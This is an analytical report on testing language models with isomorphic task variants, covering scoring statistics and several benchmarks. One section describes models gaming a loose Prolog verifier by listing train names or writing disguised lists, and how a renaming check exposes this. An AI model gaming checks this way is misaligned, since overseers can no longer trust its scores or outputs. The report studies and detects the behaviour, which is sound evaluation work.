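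Fascendini and colleagues discuss a related objection, that it is rational to expect a trick in anything that looks like a riddle, because riddles nearly always have one. They reply that the model still isn't checking whether this particular text needs a trick. That is a good reply if the model relies on appearances, but it doesn't apply if the model notices the change and decides that the writer made a slip. To tell the two cases apart, a tester can ask the model afterwards how much the boat carries, or invite it to point out any suspected misprint before answering the question exactly as written.

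## Scoring a family of versions

A test produces a table showing whether the model answered each version of each task correctly. A family contains only the base task and its isomorphic variants, so near-miss variants and control tasks need separate scores. Testers can summarise the answers to a family in several ways, and a model can look systematic by one measure but not by another.

### Five scores from the same answers

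Suppose a test has F families with V versions each, and version 1 is the base task. Let p(f,v) be the share of attempts in which the model solves version v of family f, and let m(f) be the average of p(f,v) over the V versions in family f.

| Score | How to calculate it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Average of all p(f,v) | Whether the errors fall on a few families or on one version of each |
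| Variant gap | Average over families of p(f,1) minus the average of p(f,2), …, p(f,V) | Losses on some variants that gains on others cancel out |
| Worst-version score | Average over families of the lowest p(f,v) | Whether the model fails one version or nearly all of them |
| All-correct score | Number of families with every answer right, divided by F | The difference between one slip and total failure |
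| Variance between versions | Average over families of Σ(p(f,v) − m(f))² / (V − 1) | How good the model is, since one that always fails has a variance of zero |

Three imaginary models show how far these scores can diverge. Each takes a test with ten families of five versions. Model A always solves every version in eight families and never solves any in the other two. Model B always solves the base task and three variants in every family, but always fails the fourth. Model C has an 80% chance of solving each version.

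| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Variant gap | 0 points | 25 points | 0 points |
| Worst-version score | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| All-correct score, one attempt each | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| Variance between versions | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Model A is perfectly systematic but lacks two skills. Model B is unsystematic in every family. Model C is merely unreliable, and only its all-correct score distinguishes it from Model A.

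The figures for Model C's worst version and variance assume very many attempts. With few attempts, the worst-version score is too low, because choosing the lowest score also selects for bad luck. If a model solves each of a task's five versions 90% of the time and the tester tries each version four times, the lowest of the five observed scores will average about 72%. This selection effect also contributed to GPT-5's score of 0.29 on LINGOLY-TOO when only the worst version of each question counted.

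### What chance does to an all-correct score

If a model solves each version with probability p and its errors are independent, it solves all V versions in a family with probability pⱽ. A model with 90% accuracy would solve all five versions in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of five-version families. It would get at least one version wrong in the other 41% of families, even though no version is harder for it than any other.

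| Accuracy on one answer | All of 5 right | All of 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 85% |
| 95% | 77% | 44% |
| 90% | 59% | 19% |
| 80% | 33% | 3% |

An all-correct score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many answers it requires, and it cannot be used to compare benchmarks with different numbers of versions.

Real errors are rarely independent, and the dependence can push the all-correct score above or below pⱽ. The score rises when a model finds some families harder than others. If it always solves half the families and has an 80% chance on each version of the rest, its average is still 90%, but it solves all five versions in 66% of families. The score falls when the difficulty varies between versions of the same family. A model that always solves four versions and solves the fifth half the time also averages 90%, but its all-correct score is 50%. These two effects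 can cancel, so a score close to pⱽ doesn't prove that the errors were independent.

DeepSeek-R1-0528's results on VAR-MATH show how strong the first effect can be. The model averaged 82.3% over the versions of the AIME 2024 problems. With five versions of each problem, it would have got all five right on about 38% of problems if its errors were independent, but it did so on 73.7%. Most of its errors must have fallen on a minority of the problems.

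### Separating randomness from real differences

Repeated attempts show whether the versions of a task really differ for a model. Here are invented results for two families, with ten attempts at each version.

| Version | Family 1, correct out of 10 | Family 2, correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base task | 10 | 8 |
| Variant 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Variant 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Variant 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Variant 4 | 7 | 8 |
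| Average | 80% | 80% |

The calculation for family 1 has three steps:

1. Find the variance of the observed shares, which are 1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. Their squared distances from 0.8 add up to 0.26, and dividing by V − 1 = 4 gives 0.065.
2. Estimate how much of this comes from chance. With T attempts, a version with share p contributes p(1 − p)/(T − 1). The five contributions are 0, 0.010, 0, 0.027 and 0.023, which average 0.012.
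3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The variance between versions is about 0.053, and its square root is 0.23, so the versions typically differ from the family average by about 23 percentage points.

For family 2, the observed variance is 0.005, and chance alone would produce about 0.017. The estimate is therefore −0.012, which for a single family is no sign of any difference. When averaging over many families, a tester should keep the negative estimates, because replacing them with zeros would make the average too high.

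Step 2 is impossible with one attempt per version, because T − 1 is then zero. A model that tries each of five versions once and solves four could be Model B or Model C. The 30 or more attempts per version in the Alice in Wonderland study are therefore very valuable, even though the study had only four versions of its main puzzle.

### Tests for paired and clustered answers

When each base task has one variant and the model attempts each version once, the usual way to compare the two is McNemar's test. It ignores families in which both answers are right or both are wrong. If b families have only the base task right and c have only the variant right, the statistic is

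(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 base tasks and 80 of their variants. If it solves only the base task in 12 families and only the variant in 2, the statistic is 5.8 and p is about 0.02. If those counts are 18 and 8, the overall scores are still 90 and 80, but the statistic is 3.1 and p is about 0.08. The overall scores don't distinguish these cases, so a paper should include results for each item.

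With more versions or repeated attempts, a tester can use a mixed model, a regression that gives each family its own difficulty and estimates how much a change such as new names alters the chance of success. It can also adjust for token length and other features. The re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic used a mixed model to separate the effect of new questions from that of larger numbers.

The bootstrap needs fewer assumptions. The tester draws F families at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the versions and attempts of each one. The tester then recalculates the score, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Drawing individual answers instead would treat five versions of one problem as five unrelated problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions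 along with their paraphrases for this reason. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Ignoring the family structure can make the standard error much too small. If each family has V versions and answers within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean score is 1 + (V − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the answers were independent. For 100 families of five with a mean score of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 3.1 points, but treating the 500 answers as independent gives 1.8.

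Software can do most of this work. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, calculates clustered standard errors and corrects for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, testing 20 models for a variant gap at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one significant result by chance alone.

### IsoSci and the 91.3% claim

IsoSci, published in July 2026, uses a family score to answer a bigger question, whether reasoning modes improve models' logic or only help them recall facts. Its 144 pairs of problems come from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. Abdaljalil and colleagues call two problems an isomorphic pair if they meet four conditions:

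- They come from different sciences.
- They have the same type of structure, such as recalling a formula and substituting values, converting units in several steps, or applying a conservation law.
- A one-to-one replacement of the required knowledge (formulas, constants and named things) turns the solution procedure of one into that of the other.
- They have no required knowledge in common.

This is looser than the definition of an isomorphic variant used so far, because replacing one formula with another can change the arithmetic. The checking therefore relied on judgement. Three language models rated the candidates, and two experts audited a sample. The researchers then balanced the accepted pairs across the sciences to reach 144. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the new problems and was also one of the judges, but leaving out its ratings would have changed the verdict on only one of the 144 pairs.

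The checks still missed a serious fault in one of the pairs printed in the paper. The first problem is to find the probability that the average oxygen intake of 47 people falls in a certain range, and the second is to find the same for the concentration of 36 salt solutions. Both require the same statistical knowledge, which breaks the fourth condition. The listed answer to both is 0.6247, but the correct answer to the second is about 0.878. A model that solved both correctly would be marked wrong on the second.

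Abdaljalil and colleagues made five comparisons between a reasoning model or mode and a standard one. Two switched reasoning on and off in the same model, and the other three used different models. A problem counts as a gain if the reasoning version solves it and the standard version doesn't. They call a gain knowledge-dependent if it appears on only one problem in a pair, since better logic should have helped with both, and structure-invariant if it appears on both.

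| Comparison | Gain on first problem only | Gain on second only | Gain on both | Gains on both expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 11 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on and off | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 41 | 22 | 6 | 1.9 |

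Of the 69 pairs with a gain, 63 (91.3%) showed it on only one problem. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that these reasoning gains depend on knowledge, and that on short science problems reasoning works mainly as a longer search for facts.

The paper gives no baseline for this percentage. The last column of the table is this report's calculation from the published counts. QwQ-32B, for example, gained on 15 first problems and 7 second problems. If those gains were independent across the 144 pairs, about 15 × 7 / 144 = 0.7 pairs would have both on average. The total across the five comparisons would be 1.9 shared gains, which would make the percentage about 97%.

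So unrelated gains should produce a high percentage. The observed 91.3% is lower than that because there were six shared gains, when chance would produce about two. If the five comparisons are independent, chance would produce six or more only one or two times in a hundred. By the same baseline, chance would give QwQ-32B about 97%, so its lower figure of 77.8% is a sign that some gains carry over. Abdaljalil and colleagues instead describe that figure as "well above chance".

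That sign is weak because four of the six shared gains come from one comparison, and all five comparisons use the same problems. Also, a shared gain is possible only where the standard model failed both problems. If it tended to fail them together, perhaps because both were hard, some excess of shared gains would appear even without any improvement in logic.

Many of the gains may not be improvements. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 right answers and lost 20, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. McNemar's test detects no effect in either case (p = 1.0). Each model answered each problem only once, so these changes could be chance variation on borderline problems, which would usually affect just one problem in a pair. Compared with GPT-4o-mini, the reasoning model o3-mini gained 16 right answers and lost 87. These three comparisons account for 45 of the 75 individual gains.

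Guessing and unusable answers can also produce isolated gains. Of the pairs, 103 are multiple-choice questions with four options, where a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Qwen3-32B gave no usable answer to 88 of the 288 problems with reasoning on and 86 with it off, and the main results count these as wrong. Excluding these problems barely changed the percentage, but it does not remove the effect of guessing or close calls.

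IsoSci's results could therefore mean that reasoning helps recall, that it helps logic a little, or that it only changes which problems models get wrong. Repeated attempts at each problem would help to distinguish the last explanation from the other two.

### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Google published in November 2026, uses repeated attempts. Its 544 easy questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that a model gets four attempts at each question and that a family counts only if all 16 answers are right. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also describes the requirement as 16 right answers in a row.

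The researchers sampled each question six times. The usual score for four attempts is the share of all possible sets of four samples in which every answer is correct. A model that gets five of its six answers right passes in 5 of the 15 possible sets, so it scores one third on that question.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right and averaged 85.8% under this rule. The 89% baseline in the opening section assumed one answer per question. With 16 answers, a model that gets 97% of single answers right would score 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, if its errors were independent, so these models were much more consistent than independent errors would predict.

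The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors were independent, it would have answered every version correctly in 70% of the families, but it did so in 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families. If they all fell within the other 7.6%, it got about 29% of the answers in those families wrong. A developer can look for what the difficult questions have in common, which would be less useful if every question carried a small risk of error. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark.

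The concentration does not show that the models react differently to different versions of a question. A family can fail because the model always gets one variation wrong or because it sometimes gets all four wrong. Kelly and colleagues also define a score for repeated attempts at a single question, and comparing it with the family score can help distinguish these cases. If all four versions of a question are equally hard, a model that passes one should usually pass the others.

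How the questions were selected also affects the scores. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This removes questions that are too easy to be informative, but it also makes the benchmark overstate how often models fail easy questions in general. The filter is not very strict. If all five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the question would still qualify 46% of the time.

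Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, although at least three of the four raters solved every seed question. That average doesn't measure how consistent people would be over 16 answers, so there is no human score to compare with the 85.8%.

The benchmark's margins of error come from resampling whole families 10,000 times, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The family is the right unit to resample, and using it makes the effective size of the test closer to 136 than to 544.

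### How many families, versions and attempts

A tester with a fixed budget has to divide it between families, versions and attempts. For the mean score, the variance of the estimate is approximately

A/F + B/(FV) + C/(FVT),

where A is the variance between families, B the variance between versions of the same family, and C the randomness within a version. More attempts reduce only the last term, while more families reduce all three. The table uses A = 0.06, B = 0.02 and C = 0.08, which is one possible breakdown for a model that averages 80%. Every design requires 500 answers.

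| Families | Versions | Attempts at each | Standard error of the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 1 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 8.1 points |

The first design is the most precise for an average, but it can't separate randomness from differences between versions. The best design depends on what the tester wants to claim, and the following rule is a reasonable starting point:

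1. Choose the number of families from the smallest variant gap that would matter. For one variant and one attempt at each version, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a gap g at the 5% level needs about 7.84 × (d − g²)/g² families, where d is the share of families in which exactly one of the two answers is right. A 10-point gap with d = 20% needs about 150 families. A 5-point gap with d = 15% needs about 460. A small pilot can supply the value of d.
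2. Choose the number of versions from how widely the claim should apply. Five are usually enough to estimate an average gap. They are too few to support a claim that a model solves every version of a particular task. If it fails a tenth of all possible versions, five random ones will include a failure only 41% of the time, and the tester needs 22 to raise this to 90%.
3. Make at least two attempts at each version, so that it is possible to measure randomness at all, and about five to estimate it well across many families. A claim about one particular version needs about 30. With only five attempts, a version that the model solves half the time can easily score anywhere from 20% to 80%.

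Testing 150 families with five versions each and five attempts per version requires 3,750 answers from each model. If that is too many, the tester can try every version once and repeat only a random sample of families. Repeating only the families with errors would make the model look less reliable than it is.

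## Testing the rule a model writes down

When a model solves one version of a task and fails another, the second version may be harder for it, or it may have made a random error. A tester can avoid both problems by asking the model to write one general rule, then checking that rule on both the original task and a renamed copy. The model never sees the copy, so the copy's length and tokens can't affect the rule it writes. Running the rule on a computer also gives the same result every time.

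### Trains going east

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues published this method as Isomorphic Perturbation Testing in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (April 2026). They used tasks from SLR-Bench (Helff, Omar and colleagues, *SLR*, 2025), which is based on a set of train puzzles from 1980. Each task describes between 2 and 32 trains, half eastbound and half westbound, and lists the colour, length and other features of their cars. The model has to write, in the logic programming language Prolog, the shortest rule that picks out the eastbound trains.

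In the smallest example, train0 goes east and has a red car, while train1 goes west and has a blue car. One good rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. But a model can also write only "eastbound(train0)". Prolog treats anything it can't prove as false, so this one line labels both trains correctly.

The ordinary check runs the model's rule on the given trains and compares the results with the labels. Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the check can't require exact wording, so it also accepts an answer that just lists trains by name. The stricter check renames every train and car before running the rule, but keeps their colours and other features the same.

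| What the model writes | Original trains | Renamed trains |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | correct | correct |
| train0 goes east | correct | wrong |
| A train goes east if it has car0 | correct | wrong |

An output that passes the first check but fails the second counts as a shortcut. The third row is a disguised list, which looks like a rule but works only for particular cars. The names of trains and cars are interchangeable symbols, so a real rule doesn't mention them. Colours are different because if the tester also renamed "red", a correct rule would have to change in the same way. *Pretrain on Small Synthetic Data, Scale Large for Free* (2026) makes this point about rule learning in general.

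### Which models listed the trains

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks in four levels of difficulty, with one attempt at each. Here are some of the results.

| Model | Real rules, hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts, hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
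| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

With only the ordinary check, GPT-5 Nano would have scored about 77% on the hardest tasks and beaten GPT-5, a much stronger model. It wrote real rules for 99% of the easiest tasks, so it could produce the kind of answer the task called for. Across all the models studied, more than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the benchmark. Some models seem to list the trains when they can't find a rule.

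Helff and colleagues find the disguised lists especially worrying and suggest that training pushed models to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the models were trying to follow the formatting instructions. The prompt asks for a rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body", which a disguised list has and a plain list doesn't.

### The connection with checked rewards

Many reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model if the answer passes. Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are specific to models trained this way. None of the models they classed as trained without RLVR produced any.

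RLVR training doesn't always lead to shortcuts, since two of the three OLMo models in the study had it but used none. The researchers had to presume the training method for OpenAI's models. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, from the same laboratory, covers many more models. OpenAI's o3 Mini used 140 shortcuts, but GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5 used none, although they probably had some training of this kind too. Gemini 3 Flash found real rules for 81% of the tasks, almost as many as GPT-5.

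The leaderboard also only partly supports the claim that more reasoning leads to more shortcuts. The claim held for GPT-5 Mini, but GPT-5 Nano's shortcuts rose from 70 at low effort to 368 at medium, then fell to 325 at high. GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 4 to 57, then fell to 11.

A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. They used the ordinary check to reward one copy and the stricter check to reward the other. With the ordinary check as the reward, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the stricter check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

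This is good evidence that rewarding lists can teach a model to write them, although it comes from one small model and one kind of task. It doesn't show that the stricter check teaches a model to find the intended rule. In the small example, "no blue car" would pass both checks, and so would a long rule that describes each eastbound train by its features without naming it. A tester would need new trains labelled by the hidden rule to catch these. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter coding model wrote a program that reproduced about 90% of the examples it had seen, but it did no better than a smaller model on new cases.

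A loose check doesn't always have this effect on training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks for 400 steps. One reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred different tests per task. The original tests accepted many wrong programs, but the share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the model was already writing the same wrong programs before training. On new tasks, the two trained versions' scores differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

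One likely reason for the difference is that a list of trains works on every train task, whereas a wrong program usually passes the tests of only one programming task. A model can therefore learn to list trains as a general habit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) similarly concludes from 58 studies of faulty reward checks that it matters more whether a model can learn to trigger an error than how often the error occurs.

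### Writing programs for word problems

A program is also a kind of written rule. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, which a computer then ran. They used 1,121 school problems from GSM8K and 268 harder ones from the MATH dataset, with about six variants of each. The variants have new numbers but need the same calculation, so they are isomorphic in a looser sense than the renamed trains.

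Zhou and colleagues argue that a model that understands the calculation should write the same program for every variant, apart from the names and numbers. That is a little too strict, since two different programs can both be right. To calculate the income from selling the eggs left over from breakfast, a program can subtract the eaten eggs and then multiply by the price, or multiply first and then subtract the value of the eaten eggs. In practice, the study scored the programs' answers. The model also wrote a new program for each variant, so some variation between attempts remained. Running a single program on every variant's numbers would have removed it.

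The table shows accuracy on the original tasks, followed by average accuracy on the variants. The paper calls this average "all-variants accuracy", but it does not measure how often a model gets every variant of a task right.

| Model and problems | Reasoning in words | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 91.9%, 72.5% | 88.9%, 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GSM8K | 97.3%, 72.6% | 94.6%, 80.1% |
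| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GSM8K | 97.0%, 73.8% | 96.8%, 77.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 89.8%, 45.2% | 47.5%, 36.6% |

Programs narrowed the gap in most cases, but some of the remaining gap is probably not due to model errors. About 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants have a wrong answer listed, so even a perfect model would lose that many points. Zhou and colleagues say that removing these items changes the gaps only modestly. The programs also often didn't round when they should have. For example, if new numbers give 3.4 as the minimum number of books someone needs, the answer should be 4.

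### Consistent answers and correct answers

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on GSM8K problems with correct programs. In one version of the training, they replaced the names and numbers with typed variables to encourage the models to learn the general method. This made almost no difference compared with training on the ordinary problems.

After training, the models' results varied less between versions of a problem, but the gap between originals and variants shrank only slightly, from 14.4 to 13.7 points for Llama and from 8.5 to 7.2 for Mistral. Zhou and colleagues call this "consistency without correctness" and say that the models learned to fail the same way every time.

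The paper's own counts are more favourable. They are for GSM8K and the training with variables, with answers rounded where necessary. Each all-correct figure is the number of problems with a correct original minus the number of those with at least one failed variant.

| | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals correct | 83.6% | 88.2% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
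| Variants correct, on average | 76.0% | 83.1% | 55.3% | 59.8% |
| Every version correct | 45% | 69% | 21% | 37% |
| Every version wrong | 2% | 4% | 14% | 18% |

Llama failed every version of 48 problems, up from 20, but it solved every version of about 270 more problems than before, so most of the new consistency came from correct answers. Before rounding, the gap between accuracy on the originals and on the variants stayed about the same because both rose together. With rounding, the gap is only about 5 points. Wrong labels could account for much of that, although some of those labels are wrong because of rounding.

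However, the gains didn't carry over to the MATH problems, where Llama's accuracy fell slightly, and they mostly disappeared when the models reasoned in words. This is better support for the researchers' view that the training taught the models a way of writing programs for school problems rather than a general grasp of mathematical structure.

Testers should report consistency and correctness separately because either can change without the other. For example, when Qwen3-8B wrote programs for the MATH problems, its gap shrank from 45 points to 11, but only because its accuracy on the originals collapsed. To show such changes, testers can report the shares of families with every version right, every version wrong and mixed results.

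Other kinds of training can improve both. In *Beyond Compression* (2026), models had 16 attempts at each of three paraphrases of a problem. The share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in each of the three wordings rose from 26% to 58% after fine-tuning and to 84% in the final model. The share it never solved in any wording fell from 47% to 11%. The last stage of training did not further improve another model, DSMath-7B.

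### When the rule and the answer come apart

In the train tasks, the model's answer is the rule itself. In most other tasks, a model gives an answer and a rule to explain it, and that rule may not be what produced the answer.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models 480 coloured-grid puzzles and asked for both the answer grid and the rule behind it. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people. One puzzle shows a row of colours and asks for the middle one. The models received the colours as numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a rule that sorted the rarest numbers and picked the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. Renumbering the colours would expose the faulty rule, just as renaming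 the trains exposes a list.

The grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases examined. This doesn't prove that the model used the rules, since it could have found each answer first and then written a rule to fit. Settling that would require evidence from inside the model.

A model can also state the right rule and fail to apply it. When o3 saw the puzzles as images, it gave the intended rule for 40% of them but the right grid for only 29%. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models that stated the rules better tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was only 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Predicting what a model will do therefore requires checking its answers as well as its stated rule.

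Asking a model for code adds another way to fail. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, gave five models algebra problems as stories, as equations and as equations in words. Writing Python didn't consistently make the models' accuracy more even across the three forms. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures with code came from breaking the strict output format, so they are weak evidence about its algebra.

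### Tasks without a short rule

This method needs a rule that is short enough to write down and precise enough for a computer to run. The train tasks were designed to meet both conditions, and Ana's puzzle also meets them, since "choose the person who is never on the taller side" is easy to program. But nobody can write a short program that decides whether a letter is polite or an argument is convincing, even though people judge both fairly consistently.

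Zhou and colleagues left out competition problems like those in the AIME because their solutions often depend on special relationships between the numbers, and changing the numbers can make the original method useless. *Executable Functional Abstractions* (2025) shows that some competition problems can still be varied. Its method automatically wrote programs that generate variants of difficult MATH problems, and a small Llama model did better on new variants after seeing one solved example from the same program. But a program that generates good variants isn't a general rule for solving every problem of that kind.

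## What it shows when a model solves some versions and fails others

Suppose a model solves Ana's puzzle but fails the version about Dov, Eli and Fay. It may have memorised the answer "Cho", or it may have understood both puzzles and made a careless error. Several other explanations also fit, but the explanations predict different results on further tests.

### Seven explanations and their tests

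| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalled the answer | It does well only on published versions, and its wrong answers often repeat the published one | Write new problems of the same kind and compare each with its own variants. The gap should disappear |
| The model recalled a solution pattern | It solves variants with the familiar layout, but also uses the pattern where it doesn't fit | Change one detail that changes the answer, and keep the rest of the wording |
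| Knowledge of the subject helped | The gap also appears on unpublished problems and is largest for well-known subjects | Remove a fact that the solution requires. A model that still answers correctly did not need the text |
| The model did not recognise the structure | It can do every step of the variant, but doesn't see that those steps apply | Tell it how the variant corresponds to the base task, without solving either |
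| The model slipped while carrying out a step | It sets up the problem correctly, and longer solutions go wrong more often | Do the difficult step for it, for instance with a calculator |
| The failed version is harder | People and unrelated models also do worse on it | Match the versions, and give them to people |
| Chance | The failures fall on different versions each time | Try every version many times |

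More than one explanation can apply to the same model. For example, knowledge of the languages and unequal difficulty may both have contributed to the drop on LINGOLY-TOO's unpublished problems.

It makes sense to test for chance first, because there is nothing else to explain if the failures fall on different versions each time the test is repeated. The next step is to check for unequal difficulty, and then to run control tasks for the separate steps. The two-by-two design then helps distinguish a recalled pattern from a general method. A hint about the structure works best at the end, since it can also help a model that has only lost track of a step. To check for this, the tester can add an equally long hint that is true but useless to some copies of the variant.

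### Having a rule and failing to apply it

Someone who knows how to multiply will still get some twelve-digit products wrong. Linguists distinguish between competence, which is the knowledge a person has, and performance, which is what the person does with it on a particular occasion. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) take this distinction from Noam Chomsky and apply it to machine learning in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*.

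Psychologists have long struggled to infer competence from performance. A baby who doesn't search for a hidden toy may not know that the toy still exists, or may have lost interest in it. Success can also be misleading. In one test, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mixed one. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal understood "same" and "different". Later experiments showed that some animals solved the task by responding to how much variety a set contained, without comparing the items.

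Vegner and colleagues describe a similar problem with COGS, a benchmark in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. When other researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made other changes that kept their meaning, the same kinds of model did much better on sentences with new structures. Some of the earlier failures evidently came from the required output format.

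The distinction is easy to misuse, because anyone can excuse any failure by saying that the model has the rule but something got in the way. To make this claim testable, its defender has to name the obstacle and show with a control task that the model struggles with it. Removing the obstacle should then restore performance, but the change that removes it must not also do the rest of the task for the model.

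Competence also matters more for some purposes than for others. A developer who wants to fix a model needs to know whether it lacks a rule or can't count, while a user mostly needs to know how often its answers are right.

### The letter-string dispute

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with people on several kinds of analogy problem. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings without any training on the tasks. They concluded that its ability to reason by analogy was emergent, meaning that nobody had trained it to do this. de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in a paper of the same title, repeated the study with the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B and confirmed the effects on one kind of problem, the digit matrices described below.

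Another kind used strings of letters. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models keep this ability when the alphabet changes. They printed a made-up alphabet above each puzzle, with 2 to 20 letters out of order or with symbols instead of letters. If each letter in an ordinary puzzle and its answer is replaced with the character in the same position of the new alphabet, the result is a new puzzle with its correct answer, so the two puzzles are isomorphic variants.

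Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75% on the simplest puzzles, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. Some harder puzzles required a further change, such as carrying a rule over from letters to numbers. People found these difficult too, averaging 36% compared with GPT-4's 27%, so these puzzles are less useful for telling people and GPT-4 apart.

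Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids with one blank cell. A simple one has the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 with a blank. Lewis and Mitchell either moved the blank to a random cell or replaced the digits with symbols.

| Solver | Original matrices | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
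| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

New symbols made almost no difference, although that version left out puzzles in which the digits increase or decrease. Moving the blank lowered both models' scores by about 33 points. GPT-4 could find the blank in all nine positions of a sample grid, so it had not simply misread the format. When the blank is in the last cell, a model can answer by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. Moving the blank removes that help, which may explain the drop.

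In a third test, people and GPT-4 chose which of two stories was more like a given one. GPT-4 got 18 out of 18 when the right story came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second, while people scored 78% in both cases. GPT-4's scores differ by five stories, and chance alone would make all five change in the same direction about one time in 16. But GPT-4's answers in the original study had also leaned toward the first story.

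### Was counting the obstacle?

Damian Hodel and Jevin West had made part of this criticism earlier, followed by Lewis and Mitchell in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in the preprint *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) and added controls in the version published in the journal PNAS Nexus (2025).

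They used a shuffled alphabet from Hodel and West that starts with x y l k w b f z t n j r q a h and ends with p d i c s e. In this alphabet, if b f z t becomes b f z n, then p d i c becomes p d i s. Webb and colleagues argued that a solver has to count precisely to work out the letters' positions in the list, and that language models are bad at counting. If so, the failures would show little about analogy.

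They gave a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 the ability to write and run code. It used code to look up the positions, without any instruction to do so, and in the example above would turn the letters into 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10 and 21 22 23 24 → ?. These are the results:

- GPT-4 without code solved 21.7% of the puzzles.
- The version with code solved 22.5% when the researchers told it not to use code.
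- When it could use code, it did about as well as people (p = 0.92 for the difference).
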